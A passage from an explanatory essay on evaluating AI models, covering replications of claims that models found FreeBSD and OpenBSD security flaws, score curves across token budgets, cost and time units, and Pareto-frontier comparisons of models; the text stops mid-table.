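A week after AISLE's first post, Fort described a simple scanner in a follow-up, *System Over Model*. The scanner sends every file through the same three steps. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, a second request looks for flaws, and several rounds of checking are meant to reject weak findings. The scanner ran with each of six models on the whole FreeBSD file, three times on the faulty version and three times on the repaired one. It detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty version and correctly raised no alarm about it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired one.

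Sensitivity had therefore fallen from 100% to 72%, while specificity had risen from 33% to 94%. If 100 of 10,000 pieces of code were faulty, a scanner with the new rates would find 72 real flaws and raise 550 false alarms. Nearly 12% of its reports would be real, compared with 1.5% at the old rates, which would make it far more useful despite its lower detection rate. But Fort counted only false reports of this one flaw, and any other false alarms in the file would make the scanner look worse.

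Fort then ran the scanner on the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated most likely to be real and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed by the time of the post. Model fees for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, came to less than $100. These results are good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs without being told where to look. The fees can't be compared directly with Anthropic's $20,000, because the projects looked for different things and neither sum includes the human reviewers' time. Fort also doesn't report finding the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw this way.

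Such a scanner's results can vary widely from run to run. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar tried to repeat the work, running the scanner with two small models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the faulty one. Neither model's final list contained the flaw. The first model missed it while reading the file, and the second spotted it but dropped it during checking. When clearbluejar repeated the failed steps, the first model caught the flaw all 17 times and the second kept it in 11 of 14 checks, so one run would have given the wrong impression of either model.

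False alarms were harder to remove. Only one of the first model's 30 findings was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw clearbluejar was looking for. An extra checking step, using the same model, cut the list to five. That step also kept the FreeBSD flaw in all five trials when clearbluejar supplied that finding separately. The exercise cost about $12. Clearbluejar sells a course on building such systems, but published the code and the results, including the failures.

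One famous flaw is a poor basis for a general detection rate, and AISLE's own later benchmark suggests that the FreeBSD flaw was unusually easy to find. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 real flaws that AISLE's systems had found in eight projects. They gave ten cheap models the relevant files without describing the flaws. With four attempts at each flaw, the best model found 65 of the 95. On the 45 flaws in C, the main language of both operating systems' kernels, the median model found 31%. On average, a single attempt found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four.

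Simecek and colleagues note that HoF-Bench measures sensitivity but can't measure specificity, because every set of files in it contains a known flaw. They also report between three and four distinct findings for each flaw that a model rediscovered, though nobody checked whether the extra ones were real. The number of findings per rediscovered flaw would probably be higher across a whole project, where many files contain no flaw.

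### Which claims survive

The two flaws are real, and none of the rival tests contradicts Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found them by itself. Anthropic's broader claim, that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws, was much harder to check in April because developers had fixed less than 1% of them and Anthropic was withholding the details.

AISLE's narrow claim also holds up. The claim is that eight named models each spotted the FreeBSD flaw in one attempt when given the faulty function and notes on its inputs. Semgrep's function-only runs, which used mostly different models, support it. Others then broadened the claim. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said that AISLE could "replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with smaller models, and the headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* went further. AISLE's first test doesn't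 support either broader version, because it left out the search for flaws and only one of the eight models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

Semgrep's headline claim was that none of its five models could find the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". This is roughly true of its whole-file prompt, if being given the faulty function counts as such a hint. It is wrong as a claim about what the models can do, because Opus 4.6, running in Vidoc's system, found both flaws without a person pointing it to the function.

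None of these tests had a cheap model build an exploit, so they don't support the claim that cheap models match Mythos at building them. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later limited AISLE's claim to finding flaws and explicitly excluded exploits. The distinction matters for decisions about access because, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic had worried most about the exploit stage. Epoch AI's independent review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly measure this stage.

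It is still unclear whether Mythos is much better at finding flaws for the same money. Epoch AI notes that reports of serious flaws rose sharply after the model's release, but so did spending on the search, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws probably has more to do with raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, but only one was real, and it was minor. Fort counts three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic, but these counts don't show how hard either company looked.

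Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) came closer to a direct comparison in August. It used 144 known flaws of a different kind, missing permission checks. Mythos found 20 of them, a sensitivity of 13.9%, and 80% of the flaws it reported were real. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, and 76.5% of the flaws it reported were real. Mythos came 15th of 17 on sensitivity, but it ran in a different harness from the other models, and Semgrep used a different rule to match its findings to the known flaws. A change of harness alone altered another model's sensitivity 6.5-fold, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the gap is due to Mythos itself.

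Security teams can now apply for access to newer Mythos models (Anthropic, 2026), so an outside tester could run a fairer comparison. The tester would give Mythos and a cheap model the same harness, budget and mixture of faulty and repaired files, without labelling which files were faulty.

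## Measuring performance at several budgets

A tester who gives two models the same budget still has to choose how large that budget is. A score curve avoids that choice by showing the score at every budget up to some limit. Much of the evidence on such curves comes from McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, who measured them for 12 models and seven benchmarks, though they did not test every model on every benchmark.

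### How to measure a score curve

Evaluators don't have to run a model again for each budget. They can run it once with a large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it first gave a correct answer. Then

score at budget t = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs.

Suppose a model attempts a task four times. Three runs succeed, after 0.4 million, 2 million and 9 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The score is 25% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million. Calculating all three scores from the same runs assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. A model told it had few tokens left might explore less and answer sooner, so its real score at small budgets could be higher than the one calculated here.

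Only the budget should vary. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment in one simple harness, in which the model reasons, uses a tool if the task allows one, reads the result and continues. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaced older text with a summary whenever the total passed 130,000 tokens. Without the summaries, a curve might have flattened just because the model couldn't take in more text. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without it.

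After each submission, the model received feedback on whether the answer was right or, in runs without feedback, only confirmation that the harness had saved it. In both cases the model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if another model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent.

Evaluators also need a rule for when a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and calculate

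[score(limit) − score(limit / 2)] / log₁₀(2),

which is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If it is below 1, they count the curve as flat. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so a flat curve is one that gained less than about 0.3 points. That is a demanding standard. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes in 500 runs are enough for a curve to count as still rising. Their FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks, so a single late success in 60 runs is enough there, and luck could easily produce one.

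### How much larger budgets helped

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks. One was HealthBench, in which a model grades responses in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. For each benchmark, they compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at their own limit. The last column of the table converts their average gains to a common scale, because some budgets grew far more than others.

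| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied so much between models that the averages don't predict any one model's gain well. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain beyond typical budgets on the two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for Terminal-Bench, where the budget grew by only 37%. The 1.3-point gain there works out to about 9 points per tenfold increase in budget, close to the rate on FrontierMath.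 The estimate is rough, but all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the budget limit.

AISI's own blog post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks from the same two benchmarks. This is compatible with the small software gains because the two results start from different budgets.

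Leaderboards for these benchmarks limit time or the number of steps, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent in tokens. Their estimates range from 0.9 million to 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench and from 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The paper measures gains from the top of each range, after the models had already solved most of the tasks they would ever solve, while the blog post starts near the bottom. The top of the Terminal-Bench range is a generous starting point because it corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours, and the median task allows 15 minutes. The blog post therefore probably deserves more weight in judging how far an ordinary Terminal-Bench score understates a model, but someone who already tests at 7 million tokens should use the paper.

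The other two benchmarks cover cybersecurity and reuse earlier AISI data, all collected with feedback. The first has 71 short challenges, which ten models attempted with up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens.

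In cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of points, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each further gain therefore takes more tokens. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 10 million and the five after that another 20 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on two simulated attacks, with no sign of flattening between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

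Small budgets miss much of what a model can do, partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. When the human time doubles, the tokens needed rise by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2, so a fixed budget rules out the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

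### Where the curves flattened

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench and the 71 cyber challenges, every model was still improving at the limit. Results on the other benchmarks varied by model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while newer models generally kept improving for longer. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score flattened at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview's at a high one, while the other three models were still improving. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to solve, and readers need to see the score to tell which.

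A curve can also flatten because the runs have stopped. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and few had used up their tokens. On Terminal-Bench, where the curves kept rising, about a third of runs used all their tokens. A harness that pushed models to try new approaches might have produced further gains on the other four benchmarks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by researchers at the testing organisation METR, joelbkr gives a similar example. Agents on PostTrainBench have ten hours to improve a small language model, but several stopped after two to four hours on average, so a higher limit alone would not change their results.

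McFadyen and colleagues also asked what had improved from one generation of models to the next. They separated reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs for those tasks). On the six benchmarks where they could do this, reach improved on all six, reliability on five and efficiency on only four. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models solved more tasks but didn't use clearly fewer tokens per task.

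A test with a small budget can miss much of this improvement, and this affects estimates of how fast models are progressing. AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, but the averages don't show these losses.

### One long run or ten short ones

Evaluators can spend a budget on one long run (serial spending) or divide it among several independent runs (parallel spending). McFadyen and colleagues compared one run on the whole budget with ten runs on a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

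| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Splitting the budget helps early on when each attempt is short, as with exam questions. A programming task needs a long run to produce anything useful, so ten short runs may all fail. Newer models tend to gain less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six did better with one long run.

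The HealthBench result is probably too high. A small model marked the answers, and its scores often differed noticeably from those of two stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions about equally often. That holds for an average, but the ten-run score depends on the best of ten noisy marks, which is more likely than a single mark to be too high. This problem barely affects Humanity's Last Exam, because the same small model wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers there.

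Repeated runs can also remove an apparent plateau. According to joelbkr's post, researchers expected scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as they added attempts, but the scores kept rising. Scores within a single attempt did usually level off over time. Taking the best of many attempts works on RE-Bench because agents can see their scores as they go and keep the highest. Anyone who claims that a model has "reached its limit" should therefore say whether they mean in one run or across many.

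### What a score without a budget leaves out

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues from results like these in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, that single-number benchmarks obscure what models can do. Models now score higher when they reason for longer, run in better harnesses or work in groups, all of which use more computation. A single score shows performance at only one level of compute, often an unstated one. Brown proposes publishing performance against compute instead, including for companies' safety tests.

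A missing budget matters more when scores rise steeply as the budget grows. On HealthBench, a reader can learn nearly as much from one score at 16,000 tokens as from the whole curve, at least with the harness McFadyen and colleagues used. On FrontierMath, the same model can gain more than ten points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Readers can't know which case applies until someone has measured the curve, and many sources don't even report the budget they used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, leaderboards and company documents that reported results on the benchmarks they studied. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

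### Tokens, money or time

A curve also needs a unit for its horizontal axis, and the choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

If both models' scores rise by d points with each doubling of the budget, GPT-5.5 loses d points in a comparison at equal cost, because it gets half as many tokens. It therefore leads at equal cost only if it leads by more than d points at equal tokens. At the average rate on FrontierMath, d is about 3.5 points, so a three-point lead at equal tokens would become a deficit of about half a point at equal cost.

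"Tokens" can mean different things. AISI's budgets count everything a model reads and writes, including text that an agent rereads at every step, while other charts count only output. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows that the model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million in the company's tests. At that ratio, a total budget of 10 million tokens includes only about 100,000 tokens of output. Developers also give large discounts on text a model has already read, 98% in this case, so total tokens are a poor guide to the bill.

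Two comparisons from autumn 2026 show how the measures diverge. They come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and both use the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Models | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon | 53 and 53 | 27,000 and 62,000 | $3.26 and $1.99 | Not compared here |
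| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon | 60 and 61 | Neon about 15% more | $7.76 and $6.44 | 36 and 21 minutes |

GPT-6 Astra used less than half as many output tokens as Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon was cheaper because Google was offering a 50% discount. At its full price of $3.98 per task, Argon would cost more than Astra, even though neither model had changed. Gemini 4 Neon produced more output than Carbon but finished sooner and cost less, because its output was faster and its token prices were lower. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a similar index score, but cost more because its prices were 2.5 times as high.

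A single model can also give the same answer, with the same number of tokens, in less time but at a higher price. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's Fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price.

This problem predates language-model agents. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared neural networks by their number of parameters (the values a network learns in training), the arithmetic they perform and their speed. The Universal Transformer, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, looked efficient by parameter count but not by arithmetic. The opposite was true of the Switch Transformer, which has a very large number of parameters but uses only some of them for each input.

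The same paper gives a starker example, an image model that cuts pictures into patches. With the smallest patches, the model has slightly fewer parameters than with the largest, yet does about 84 times as much arithmetic and takes about 65 times as long per image. Dehghani and colleagues warned that researchers could misrepresent a model's efficiency, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the favourable measures. They recommended plotting curves against every available measure of efficiency.

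Performance is usually best plotted against money for a buyer, and against time for someone waiting for an answer. Cost and time figures go out of date as prices and hardware change. Token counts last longer, so evaluators should publish them as well, with separate counts for new input, reread input and output. Anyone could then recalculate the cost at current prices.

### Cost, extrapolation and missing feedback

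The most practical objection to full curves is that they are expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average cyber run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, running all 71 challenges five times would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute or a large developer can easily afford that, but a university group testing a dozen models on several benchmarks may not be able to. Costs can also be much higher, as with Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index. joelbkr accepts that it is reasonable for benchmark designers to spend their money on more tasks and more models instead.

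Evaluators can save money by stopping when extra tokens no longer help. AISI suggests looking for the budget at which the average cost of a success is lowest, because beyond it more and more of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. That budget suits someone deciding whether a model is worth using, but it is too small to show what the model could do for a determined user with plenty of money.

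Another way to save money is to extend a curve from cheaper runs, but nobody yet knows how reliable this is. The METR researchers expected the RE-Bench curve to bend, and it didn't. On FrontierMath, the curves of the two oldest models did bend. AISI notes that METR's results suggest gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks. A success rate can't keep rising by a fixed amount each time the budget doubles, because it can't pass 100%. If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is safe to conclude that the model can do at least that well. Any figure for a larger budget is a forecast, and anyone who quotes it should say so.

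The objection that real users often can't tell a model whether it has succeeded is harder to answer. McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback partly address it. On FrontierMath, a larger budget added 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it, so the gain hardly depended on being told the result. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget added 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it.

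But even the runs without feedback earned credit for a correct answer that the model later replaced with a wrong one, so a user who received only the final answer would do worse. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small trial, having another model pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. The final-answer curve is better evidence for claims about everyday use, while a curve that credits any correct answer suits claims about work that people or programs can check.

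### Do the autumn 2026 releases report curves?

The most prominent results from OpenAI's autumn releases were single scores and pairs of points. *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, leads with scores such as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It also reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Including the times makes this more informative than two scores alone, because it shows that the new model was both better and faster.

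In November, OpenAI promised better results with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also noted that the Claude results left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used.

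If those figures are right and neither model does worse with a larger budget, GPT-6.2 Astra leads at every budget between the two costs. The comparison doesn't show which model is better outside that range. GPT-6.2 Astra might run out of tokens on a smaller budget, and Claude Fable 5.2 might catch up on a larger one.

Outside evaluators come closer to publishing curves. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) plots models at several reasoning-effort settings against cost and output tokens per task. These points differ from a budget curve because the model decides how much to spend at each setting. Evaluators also run each setting separately, so the score can fall as effort rises. On GDP.pdf, a visual reasoning test, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the next setting up. McFadyen and colleagues' method rules out such drops because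 it never takes back credit for a correct answer.

Headline scores usually come from the top setting. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 at $6.44 and 21 minutes. A buyer with $10 to spend per task would need to know how Claude Fable 5.2 performs at a lower setting before choosing between them.

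## Comparing models on a Pareto frontier

A buyer choosing among dozens of models, each with several settings, can use a Pareto frontier to shorten the list before studying any score curves. Each option is a model together with its harness, settings and budget. The frontier leaves out every option that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

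### How to find the frontier

With two dimensions, cost and score, finding the frontier takes three steps:

1. Sort the options from cheapest to dearest, putting the higher score first where two cost the same.
2. Keep the first option.
3. Go down the list and keep each option that scores higher than everything above it. If two options tie on both cost and score, keep both or drop both.

The next table applies these steps to the hypothetical models A and B, each at budgets of $1, $10 and $100 per task.

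| Option | Score | Best score above it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at $1 | 50% | None | Keep |
| B at $1 | 30% | 50% | Drop |
| A at $10 | 60% | 50% | Keep |
| B at $10 | 60% | Tied with A at $10 | Keep |
| B at $100 | 85% | 60% | Keep |
| A at $100 | 62% | 85% | Drop |

B at $1 is off the frontier because A does better at the same price. A at $100 is also off the frontier, even though it is A's best result, because B solves far more tasks at that price. The four remaining options show which model to use at each budget, and neither model is best at every budget.

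The same steps work on a real leaderboard. Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, has language models play one another at ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models on 147,015 matches and measured each model's cost per turn. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of matches, counting a draw as half a win.

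| Model | Cost per turn | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.13¢ | 77.8 | Keep |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23¢ | 119.2 | Keep |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.04¢ | 210.6 | Keep |
| Next 4 models | 1.38–2.14¢ | 183.1 at best | Drop |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.40¢ | 278.4 | Keep |
| Next 10 models | 2.50–6.49¢ | 266.1 at best | Drop |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.24¢ | 361.1 | Keep |
| Next 19 models | 7.86–24.82¢ | 356.1 at best | Drop |
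| Gemini 4 Carbon | 27.74¢ | 424.1 | Keep |

Six of the 39 models remain. GPT-6 Luna is one of them, despite having the lowest rating of all, because no model is cheaper. The cheapest option is always on this kind of frontier, however badly it performs, so being on the frontier doesn't by itself show that a model is good.

A buyer can narrow the frontier further by setting a minimum score and a maximum price, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. Someone who needs a rating of at least 250 and can pay up to 10¢ per turn is left with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Argon would win about 62% of matches against Sol but costs three times as much. The choice depends on how much a win is worth to the buyer. Cost-adjusted metrics are meant to include that value in a single number.

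The frontier also depends on the mix of tasks. Plomecka and colleagues gave all ten games equal weight, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall. But in one game, Carbon had the lowest rating of all 39 models and the highest cost per turn. The overall chart would badly mislead a buyer who cares mainly about that kind of game.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Much of the current interest in cost frontiers for AI agents goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 Princeton University paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues. At the time, researchers were competing to build agents that planned, debugged or reflected on their own mistakes, and they mostly reported only accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues reran three of these agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval and recorded the cost as well.

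They compared them with three much simpler methods, each of which ran the model's program on the example tests that came with the problem and tried again if it failed:

- **Retry** asked the same model again, up to five times in all.
- **Warming** did the same but raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, on later attempts.
- **Escalation** started with a cheap model and moved to a dearer one after each failure.

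The table gives averages over five runs. Every method in it uses GPT-4 throughout, except escalation, which uses GPT-4 only as a last resort.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

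LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB cost 2.6 times as much as warming but stays on a strict Pareto frontier because it scored 0.1 points higher. That lead is too small to distinguish from variation between runs, since LDB's five runs ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% and warming's from 92.1% to 93.9%.

These results undermined the belief that planning and reflection had caused the gains in accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper comparing such agents with these simple methods on HumanEval. They concluded that evaluators should control for cost even if they only want to know which ideas work, because anyone can raise accuracy by retrying. The result might not hold for harder work, because HumanEval problems are short and come with tests that an agent can use to decide when to try again. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that elaborate methods might still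 help on larger programming tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues also noted that developers could game a frontier through their choice of cost measure. The French company Mistral had promoted a model with a chart that used active parameters, the part of a network that works on each token, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, an earlier Mistral model, Mixtral 8x7B, appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues warned that evaluation on several dimensions would lose its usefulness if every developer chose the stand-in that suited its own model.

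Even an accurate cost in dollars can mislead if the benchmark doesn't match how people use the product. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels and gives them all the questions about a book at once. Under those conditions, a method that looks up only the relevant passages costs about half as much as one that reads the entire book. Readers usually ask one question at a time, and then the lookup method costs less than a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy.

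### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, known as HAL, that the Princeton group led next. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. This took 21,730 runs, each one agent's attempt at one task, and cost about $40,000. A shared harness ran the tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once and recorded every model call and its cost.

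HAL found that higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a very cheap model, was on it for seven. Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Tests of newer models show the same thing. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 for about a twelfth of the cost. The evaluation company Arena (2026) found that, on tasks from real users, Claude Opus 5 cost almost twice as much at maximum effort as at high effort but scored slightly lower. The next table sets these cases beside two from HAL, the second taken from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

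| Test | Dearer option | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use: 40.0%, $1,577 | GPT-5 in SeeAct: 42.3%, $171 |
| GAIA (research questions) | o3 in a general-purpose harness: 28.5%, $2,828 | Another agent: 57.6%, $1,686 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Claude Opus 5: 82.7%, $191 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 83.6%, $16 |
| Agent Arena (per task) | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort: +11.95, $3.31 | Claude Opus 5, high effort: +12.19, $1.78 |

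The cost differences in this table are much more convincing than most of the score differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555, so the two may well be equally good. A buyer would still need another reason to pay twelve times as much for Claude Opus 5.

A model may look like poor value, and fall below the frontier, only because it was run in the wrong harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the best result on Princeton University's *HAL* site had been 51.1% for $412, with Claude Opus 4.1 in a harness built for the benchmark. The site now reports 77.8% for $87, with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting grading errors by hand raised the score to 95.5%, and the Princeton group declared the benchmark solved.

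HAL has since paused adding new models in order to study reliability, so anyone choosing a model today needs a more recent leaderboard.

### Lucky runs on the frontier

The procedure treats every measured score as exact, which lets luck onto the frontier. Suppose ten models are equally good and differ only in price. Only the cheapest belongs on the frontier. But measured scores vary by chance, and the procedure keeps each model that happens to beat all the cheaper ones. The second-cheapest has a one in two chance of doing so, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number kept is

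1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9,

so about two of the ten models would get onto the frontier by luck.

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) used HAL's records for seven benchmarks to compare the accuracy of each option on the frontier with that of the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Small benchmarks make this almost inevitable. When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which they disagree help to separate them. If the agents are equally good, the chance that all m disagreements favour the same agent is

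2 × (1/2)^m.

If two agents are equally good, the chance that all their disagreements favour the same agent is 6.25% for five disagreements and 3.1% for six, so at the usual 5% level an agent needs a lead of at least six tasks. On the 48 programming tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed, six tasks are 12.5 percentage points. In practice each agent solves some tasks that the other misses, and they estimated that the true gap would have to be about 21 points for a test to detect it 80% of the time.

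The leading agent on those 48 tasks cost $170.78. Another agent cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because 48 tasks are too few to tell whether the gap is real, and a real gap of that size would matter a great deal. A team choosing between them should try both on more of its own tasks before paying five times as much.

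Testing every candidate in full can be expensive. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a cheaper method called successive halving, which spends a little on testing every agent, drops the worse half and repeats with the rest. About 80% of the time, it found an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one, for $354 instead of $5,400 for full testing. The simulation assumed that testers knew the cost of each task in advance, which they normally don't, and the method's advantage shrank without that knowledge.

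Published costs can be wrong too. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated HAL's costs from the token records and found that one run listed at $489.29 should have been listed at $41.76, apparently because the software had counted reused text twice. An error that large could easily remove a good option from the frontier. For most runs, though, the published and recalculated costs were close.

### More dimensions make a weaker claim

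Cost and accuracy leave out most of what buyers care about, including speed and reliability. Adding more dimensions also makes it easier for an option to be on the frontier, because it only has to beat each rival on one dimension, and every new dimension gives it another chance to do so.

Suppose 100 options have scores that are independent of one another on every dimension. With two dimensions, the calculation is the one for the ten equal models. The i-th cheapest option is on the frontier if it has the best score among the i cheapest, which has a chance of 1/i. With three dimensions, that option must be undominated among the i cheapest on the other two. In general, if M(n, d) is the expected number of undominated options among n options on d dimensions,

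M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n,

starting from M(n, 1) = 1. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) proves a theorem from which this sum follows. For very large n there is a simpler approximation:

M(n, d) ≈ (ln n)^(d − 1) / (d − 1)!

| Dimensions, including cost | Expected on the frontier, out of 100 (exact sum) | Approximation |
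|---|---|---|
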